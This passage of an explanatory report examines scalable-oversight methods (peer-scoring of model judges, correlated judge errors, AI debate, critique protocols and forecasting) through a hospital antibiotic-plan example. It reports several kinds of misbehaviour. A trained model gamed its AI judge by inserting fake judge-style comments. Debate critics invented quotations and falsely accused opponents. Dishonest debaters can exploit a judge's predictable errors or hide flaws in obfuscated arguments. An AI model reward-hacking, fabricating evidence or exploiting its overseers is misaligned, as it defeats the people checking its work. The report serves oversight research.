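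Let K be the number of options, A the system's accuracy, and q the share of these "no" cases in which the system chose something other than the option the specialist ruled out. When the system is right, it never chose the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the K − 1 wrong options, so she ruled out the system's choice with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

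1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If the system avoided the ruled-out cause in 135 of the 150 cases, q is 0.9 and its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. This estimate is less precise than one based on the same number of correct answers. To match that precision, the hospital needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" answers, or about 3.9 times as many here.

On a set of medical abstracts sorted by disease, the estimate from "no" answers alone was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from correct labels. On 496 financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8% compared with 19.4%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from known labels, so their simulated specialists never made the mistakes that real ones would. The formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1, which is 3 with four options and 15 with sixteen.

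The hospital can't apply the formula to the rotation plan itself because the plan isn't a choice among fixed options. The hospital could learn how often the system identifies the cause of an outbreak, which is useful background but doesn't show whether this schedule is safe.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Scoring judges against one another works best when their mistakes are unrelated, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on an exam with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. On the test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question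 wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Shared errors also bias judges towards models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked other models' answers without a key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version with known answers (51% against 41%). Judges' marks correlated with their similarity to the model they were marking, at 0.84 on average. Part of this was due to the marked models' accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it.

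Later work measured the correlation between judges' errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models and prompts to check product labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked models to judge factual claims and other statements, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity.

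| Work | Judges | Error correlation within a model family | Across families | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | not given | not given | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open models, in pairs | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, so their votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with similarly correlated errors could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

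Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept one with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each wrongly approve 10% of unsafe plans. If their errors are independent, both models will approve 1% of the unsafe plans. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5%. Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared false approvals in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' verdicts and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

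Shared errors can make peer prediction score a less accurate judge above a more accurate one. In the earlier example of experts with a shared error, the experts' ratings correlate at 0.8 with each other. If the ratings and the true quality are normally distributed, a rating that correlates at r with a colleague's gets an expected peer-prediction score of −½ ln(1 − r²). An expert with the shared error scores 0.51. A judge who reports the true quality exactly correlates at only 0.63 with the others and scores 0.26. She could score higher by explaining where the others go wrong, since that would help predict their answers, but she can't do so if she can submit only a rating.

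The truth serum can still reward a minority that knows better, but it can't detect an error that every judge shares. If all the judges have the same false belief about how bacteria spread, they will all say "safe", predict that everyone will say "safe", and score zero. A panel that unanimously and correctly said "safe" would also score zero.

Panels of models can still be useful. *SynthAVE*'s panel was more accurate than any of its members. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement between different models outperformed a single model trained to check reasoning. The whole panel shared a real error on only 4 of 198 science problems, and these errors came from conventions the models shared, such as how to report an enthalpy. Panels probably do worse on a safety question if every model relies on the same incomplete studies.

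For the hospital, what the judges have seen matters more than how many there are. Adding ten similar models to Kohli's nine would raise their combined value from 2.2 independent votes to 2.4. A nursing-home doctor who has seen resistant infections arrive with transferred patients could add close to a full vote, if her mistakes are unrelated to the models'.

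## Having two models argue before a judge

The committee can't know in advance whether the fact that would rule out the rotation plan is in a record, a study or a nursing-home doctor's memory. In a debate, one model defends the plan while another searches for that fact and is rewarded for finding what is wrong with the plan. The judge then decides between them.

### The protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the simplest version in five steps.

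1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that said the most true and useful things.
5. The winner earns a reward at the loser's expense, and training adjusts both models to win more often.

After training, developers can stop at step 2 and use the first answer, because the model has learned to give answers that would survive a debate. For an important decision like the antibiotic plan, a committee would probably want to read the debate as well.

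Many later experiments use a proposer, which offers and defends a solution, and a critic, which looks for faults in it. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer without an opponent.

### Why honesty might win

The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate the process with two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the price of flights, but if Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it. One line of argument between strong opponents is therefore evidence about all the lines they did not pursue.

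The full case for an answer is a tree in which each claim rests on further claims, but a judge can settle the whole tree by checking one leaf. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of that range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and test whether the last number is prime. Alice cannot win with a false total unless Bob misses the error.

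The general result comes from the theory of computation. Let H(q, x, y) = 1 mean that the judge accepts claim q after hearing Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y. With perfect play, Alice wins a debate of two statements exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, when some statement of hers survives every possible reply. Each extra statement adds another "some" or "every". A judge who can only check an explanation from one side can handle the problems in NP, the class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof. With debate, a judge with the same abilities can handle every problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger. It includes finding the winner of a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

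Irving and colleagues treat this result as an analogy, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs at the end of a debate. The only experiment they report results for used images of handwritten digits. A small network recognised 59.4% of the digits from six pixels of each image. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The liar had to commit to one false digit beforehand and did much better without that rule.

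### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested the protocol with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters had several tricks. One was to make an ambiguous claim and decide later what it had meant. The researchers stopped this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the argument continued. A debater who changes the meaning of a claim will probably contradict the copy.

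The researchers could not find a way to counter a subtler strategy, which they call the obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater starts from a false answer and picks a related claim that would support it but has about an even chance of being false. He then supports that claim in the same way, and so on many times. The result is a large argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and neither debater knows where.

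Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody is known to have found. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself and cites a test that proves it. The dishonest debater says that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. One of the dishonest debater's two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors. She can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her proof.

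Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were more worrying, because the judge had no obvious way to tell the dishonest ones from the honest ones. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. The other 95% of the time, every step the judge checks is correct, just as it would be in an honest argument.

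The honest side can't always avoid the problem by writing out its whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own computation may be short while the version a person could judge is too long for the model to produce. A protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) guarantees that the honest side can win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write that long version in full.

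Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust a large argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or so robust that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. After watching similar schemes, an infection specialist might be rightly 90% confident that the rotation will fail but unable to write down steps that a hospital manager could check.

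### Making the critic give probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't need to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

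This puts Alice at a disadvantage if she uses an obfuscated argument. If she has hidden a mistake that neither of them can locate, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her subclaims. To win, she would have to show that one of these probabilities is unreasonable, and she can't do that reliably because she doesn't know where the mistake is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does.

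Even if Alice is honest and her claim is true, she can be sure of winning only if she finds subclaims that she can defend and that make the argument stable, meaning that small changes in their probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose a plan is safe only if 20 independent things all go right. If each has a 99% chance, the plan has an 82% chance of being safe, but at 95% each this falls to 36%. That argument is unstable, and nobody on a hospital committee can tell 95% from 99% by judgement. If the plan instead has three independent safeguards and any one of them is enough, the argument is stable, because lowering each safeguard's chance of working from 90% to 80% only lowers the chance of safety from 99.9% to 99.2%.

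The protocol rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which is true when Alice is arguing that the plan is safe. If she were arguing that the plan is dangerous, rejecting her argument would allow the plan to go ahead. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the side that wants to act.

The theorem's original definition of stability used the probability of one subclaim given others, which led to an error in the main proof. A July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. The theorem still treats human judgement as an oracle that answers every simple question correctly, so it gives no guarantee when the judge gets one of those questions wrong.

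### What 507 human judges did

Early experiments asked judges questions about a long story that only the debaters could read. Very short debates in 2022 did not help, but longer ones in 2023 and 2024 made judges more accurate than consultancy did. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), judges of most tasks could see everything the debaters saw. The gains were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that the gains were smaller because debaters help with a hidden story by quoting the relevant passage, which is of little use to a judge who can look it up. If so, part of the early success came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge weigh it.

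Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge questions about little-known technology. Each question offered a true statement and a false one. Someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for example, will tend to accept the false statement that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research and reject the true statement that it constrained an existing market. About half the judges in each condition held a false belief like this.

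Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues later combined the same judges' answers to get the voting results. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

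| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

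Debate clearly moved judges toward the correct answers, but the debate group began below 50% accuracy, so it had more errors to correct than the consultancy group. After the intervention, its accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's. Judging from the percentages, one group had roughly 92 judges and the other 80, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their result of 58.4% does not establish this, because its confidence interval of 49% to 67% includes the rate expected from guessing. This matters for the hospital because a committee that learns from a debate about one drug will want to apply what it learned to the next one.

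Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements, but they made up only 28% of the total. This probably explains why weighting votes by confidence helped. Letting groups talk for up to ten minutes after reading a debate didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Models made less consistent judges. The table shows six of them answering without any instruction about what to believe.

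| Model judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these models already had the relevant knowledge, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues also told models to hold the false general belief. Among the judges given this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instruction told models to answer from the assigned point of view but to abandon it for strong reasons, so these results may reflect how models follow conflicting instructions more than they reflect persuasion.

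### A harder baseline

The consultant in that study had to defend the false statement half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50%. A hospital would be using a model that is usually right and argues for its own answer. This setup, called open consultancy, is harder to beat because a judge can do well by trusting the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Confirmation Bias* that they knew of no public test in which any such protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

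Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That would raise their scores without any real checking, and would fail when the model is wrong and the person can't tell. The pattern doesn't prove this, since harder questions could also lead to longer conversations, and it did not appear in a second task about long stories.

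Their own experiment gives more direct evidence of bias. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 that they knew was usually but not always correct, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

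The lists did not help. Participants with a list were right 73% of the time and those without one 74%, while GPT-4 alone was right on 75% of the questions. Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions would have led a non-expert towards finding the mistake, so failing to find a contradiction was weak evidence that there was none.

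This experiment did not include a debate. In a smaller study, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants one argument for each answer before they chatted with GPT-3.5. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted and 75% for the model alone. An opponent could still help with confirmation bias, because it brings contradicting evidence to a judge who would otherwise stop looking. But the order matters, because if the committee reads the AI system's recommendation a week before it hears from the critic, it may become surer of the recommendation in the meantime.

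### When a single critique is enough

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy directly, though their judges were models. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from coloured grids. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, running on the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the full problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was correct.

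They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so approving everything earns a low score. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution itself. The last two columns give that rate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
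|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

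In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was alone, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less when they had a critique, apparently summarising it instead. Since both conditions failed together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone.

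Most of the benefit came from catching mistakes. In the successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help judges as much.

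Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message. Verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed in 94–99% of cases. If this also holds for hospital plans, the committee could ask an independent model for one critique and skip the rest of the debate, which would save time and give either side fewer chances to mislead.

A judge can also reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that studies rarely test whether the judge found the real flaw. Their dataset includes arguments that are right that a program is faulty but wrong about which part. In an experiment, a verdict based on such an argument counts as a success. In the hospital, the committee would send the plan back, the AI system would change the wrong part, and the committee might then approve the plan with the real flaw still in it.

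### Training models by debate

The debaters described so far were not trained to beat their judge. A model trained on a judge's rewards may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reported the first evidence that debate can slow this down. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts serve as the reward.

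Researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote solutions, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that called its answer correct. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic, writing a short critique of each solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share of verdicts. In both cases, the researchers used the true answers for measurement but not for training.

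In the baseline, rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then collapsed. The model learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge had written them, and after 30% of the training it did this in about 90% of solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak, which was slightly higher at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result.

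The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on a task without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

But the critic did not become honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for defeating them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restricts them. They used limits of 50 to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

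When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question. Adding a rebuttal made the weak judge more reliable but did not help the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that capable judges gain little from rebuttals. The researchers also used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved only slowly, which suggests that even an honest critic may have trouble persuading a poor judge.

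### When the judge is predictably wrong

A dishonest debater has to rely on a false claim somewhere but can choose which one, so a judge's predictable errors do much more harm than random ones. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of false claims. If the debater could build his argument on any of 200 false claims, and the judge's errors on them are independent, the chance that she would accept at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A debater who knows her well enough to find that claim can win, even though she rejects 99% of false claims.

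Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Debate's reliability depends on how the judge performs on the worst claims a debater can reach, not on its average performance.

In the example, a majority of three judges with independent errors would accept a given false claim only about 0.03% of the time, and the liar's chance of finding a false claim that works would fall to about 6%. The jury does not protect against a mistake that all three judges share.

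Carro and colleagues tested juries of models and found that panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tended to follow the majority. When each judge gave its own final answer after discussion, a judge that alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Forcing the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also differed in their assigned personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

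These debaters were not trained against their juries, so the tests measure how well juries do on average, not how well they resist a debater that has been trained against them. For the hospital, secret votes weighted by confidence seem better than a discussion that must end in agreement.

### What carries over to plans

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to check whether the judge was right. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that critiques help in the same way with research proposals or experimental designs. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to distinguish persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer. Expecting debate to work on a plan like the hospital's is therefore an extrapolation, but the experiments and the theory give some guidance on which parts of the problem debate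 suits.

Debate is better suited to judging whether a plan is harmful than whether it is good. To show that a plan is dangerous, a critic needs only one way in which it could cause serious damage, and debate is good at finding one line of argument and following it down to a fact. Judging whether the plan is good requires combining many effects, such as fewer resistant infections, more work for the pharmacy and some patients on a second-best drug. Irving and colleagues list this as a reason to worry, because a debate follows one line of evidence and many judgements require several. The proposer can state a total and let the critic attack any part of it, but it isn't clear that this works when the parts don't simply add up.

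Some debates can't be narrowed to a claim that anyone can check. Irving and colleagues observe that two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. Claims about next year's infections pose the same problem, because nobody can check them when the judge has to decide. In such cases, the judge should let a debater win by showing that the answer can't be known. But if she accepts that argument too easily, the best strategy will be to claim that nothing can be known. Debate also can't settle how many deaths prevented this year would justify losing the last-line drug in ten years, though it can make the committee notice that it has to choose.

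For claims that are simply true or false, the committee may not need a second model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a procedure in which a person questions one model, accepts its claim after enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. The checks must have a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the model says, and choosing them at random can provide this. Suppose the AI system claims that a schedule with 3,000 entries never prescribes a drug the ward doesn't stock. If 5% of the entries were wrong, 59 random checks would all pass less than 5% of the time. If only one entry were wrong, the checks would miss it 98% of the time, but a critic who had read the whole schedule could point to it.

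### A debate about the antibiotic plan

Suppose the committee asks one model to defend the rotation plan and another to find the most serious harm it could cause. The plan meets all five conditions on the committee's list. The defending model cites this and argues that the plan will reduce resistant infections without putting patients at serious risk.

The critic replies that the list leaves out a risk in the third month, when every ward would switch to a drug that also kills protective gut bacteria. Patients who lose these bacteria are more likely to develop *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which causes severe diarrhoea and can be fatal. It spreads easily between patients, so giving the drug to nearly everyone at once could start outbreaks. The plan would not detect them, because it counts only infections with resistant bacteria.

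The proposer answers that the wards already use this drug and have few such infections. The critic agrees, but says that only one patient in twelve now receives it. It adds that cases on the surgical ward rose from 3 to 11 during a month two years ago, when a shortage forced the ward to use the drug for most patients. The debate has now reached two claims that the committee can check, because the pharmacy can report how many patients received the drug and the laboratory can count the cases.

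If both records support the critic, the committee has found a serious risk that none of its members had thought of, without checking the rest of the plan. It could ask for a different drug in the third month, or have the wards track these gut infections too. If the records show no shortage and no rise in cases, the critic has invented its evidence. The committee should ignore that evidence but still ask a specialist about the risk, since a model can give a bad argument for a true conclusion.

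The experiments suggest some rules for this debate. The critic should be free to say that it found nothing serious, because a model that can only win by objecting will always object. Its critique should be short and cite an accessible record, which the committee should check. Ideally, the members would read the critique before forming an opinion of the plan. The committee should also test the critic on old plans with known faults, to see whether it finds more of those faults than the members do.

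The critic should probably not run on the same model that wrote the plan, because that model could easily overlook the same harms again. If neither debater thinks of a harm, the debate won't reveal it, and the committee may become more confident in the plan because it has survived an attack.

Even a perfect exchange would not settle how many patients would fall ill if every ward used the drug for a month. Eleven cases on one ward in one month show that the danger is real, but the proposer might still estimate 20 patients and the critic 200, and no record in the hospital contains the answer.

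## Forecasting what the plan would do

If the network adopted the schedule, it would know within a few months which of the debaters' forecasts, 20 or 200 gut infections, was closer. A specialist's remark that the plan "looks promising" can't be checked against the count in that way. The committee has to decide before the count is in, so it needs forecasts from people or models with a record of getting such questions right.

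### Writing a question that will resolve

"How many patients will catch a gut infection?" is still too vague to forecast, because two honest people could count different wards, months or laboratory tests. A question has a clear answer only if it specifies a measure, a date and the record used to determine the answer. A question about a plan must also include a condition, in this case that the network adopts the schedule as written.

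*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) uses a similar format to train models on questions drawn from news articles. Each question comes with background, a source of truth, a resolution date and the expected form of the answer. One asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, with parliament's official announcement as the source of truth. Good questions are hard to write. One model wrote about 745,000 candidates, and a second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer.

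A hospital measure can also change for reasons unrelated to patients' health. If the schedule prompts doctors to take more samples, the laboratory will record more resistant infections even if no more patients fall ill, so the network should first set a fixed testing policy. The most useful threshold is a number at which the committee would change its decision.

### Four forecasts and a rule for pooling them

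Suppose an infection specialist, a pharmacist and a nursing-home doctor have all made forecasts for the network before, with average Brier scores of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.20. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The committee decides to weight each expert by how far they beat that score (0.10, 0.05 and 0.05), which gives weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter. The pooled forecast is then

P = ½p₁ + ¼p₂ + ¼p₃.

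All four questions assume that every ward starts the schedule on 1 March 2027. The last two are about harm.

| Question | Specialist | Pharmacist | Nursing-home doctor | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the laboratory record at least 10% fewer resistant infections in the following year than in the year before? | 60% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Will at least 90% of antibiotic prescriptions in August 2027 follow the schedule, according to pharmacy records? | 70% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
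| Will more than 50 patients test positive for *C. difficile* in May and June 2027? | 10% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Will laboratories find bacteria resistant to the last-line drug in five or more patients, including nursing-home residents, before 1 March 2030? | 1% | 2% | 20% | 6% |

The answer to the last question depends heavily on the pooling rule. The median of the three forecasts is 2%, and averaging their log-odds with the same weights gives 2.6%. One wild guess can't move the median, but the median would also discard the doctor's 20% even if she had got it from the transfer records. For a question about harm, the plain average seems safer because a lone warning still counts. The committee should choose the rule before it sees the numbers, so it can't pick the one that gives the answer it wants. It should also ask the doctor how she arrived at 20%.

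A risk of 6% is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the experts should answer the same questions assuming the wards keep their current practice. If they put the risk under current practice at 5%, the schedule adds one percentage point, whereas if they put it at 0.5%, the schedule makes the danger twelve times as likely.

The weights are less certain than they look, because scores on single questions vary so much that, over 20 questions each, a gap of 0.05 between two experts could easily be luck. With a longer record, it is worth selecting the best forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, that compared AI forecasting systems (bots) with ten professional forecasters. A score of zero meant the two sides did equally well. The ten best bots, pooled as a team, scored −0.26 points per question, while a pool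 of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### Predicting which research will work

Forecasting the result of an experiment is probably the well-studied task closest to forecasting what an untried plan will do. In the 2010s, researchers ran prediction markets on whether published studies would replicate. Traders bought contracts that paid out if a repeat of the study found the original effect, so the price gave a probability of replication. Dreber and colleagues reported in 2015 that market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 29 of 41 psychology studies, or 71%. Those traders could read a finished paper with its data, which nobody has for a new plan.

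In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, stripped out the results, and asked language models which method in each pair had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. Their system combined a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with a program that searched for related papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Without that training, leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with the same search program.

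Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language processing. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the lead is very uncertain. Human accuracy was still low, reaching only 60% even when they counted just the researcher who had done best on each topic.

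A system can appear to forecast when it has already seen the answer. To prevent this, every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search program could retrieve only papers from before that date. Authors also usually report that their own new method won, so a system could score well by picking the newer idea. But accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not mislead the system. A model then proposed 289 other possible shortcuts. For 34 of them, including a preference for more complex ideas, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut pointed the wrong way.

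The most direct test used then-unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' ideation–execution study. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline and was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is only weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

Later work gives more reason for doubt about unfamiliar subjects. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. It picked the winner in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On tasks outside language processing, such as predicting the properties of molecules, the best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 46.0%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same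 idea when the order was swapped, so random answers would score about 25%, but picking one idea at random and sticking to it would score 50%. The training carried over better to Wen and colleagues' test pairs, where one trained version scored 67.5%. That version sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates, so its stated reasons would be of little use to a committee.

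Newer models need less special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to predict how much a proposed change would raise or lower a machine-learning program's score. Models wrote the 288 proposals, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The forecasting models saw the existing program, its score and the exact change to the code. In the table, R² is the share of variation that predictions and results have in common. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the average real change when a model predicted a change of 1.

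| Model | R² | Right direction | Real change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.72 |
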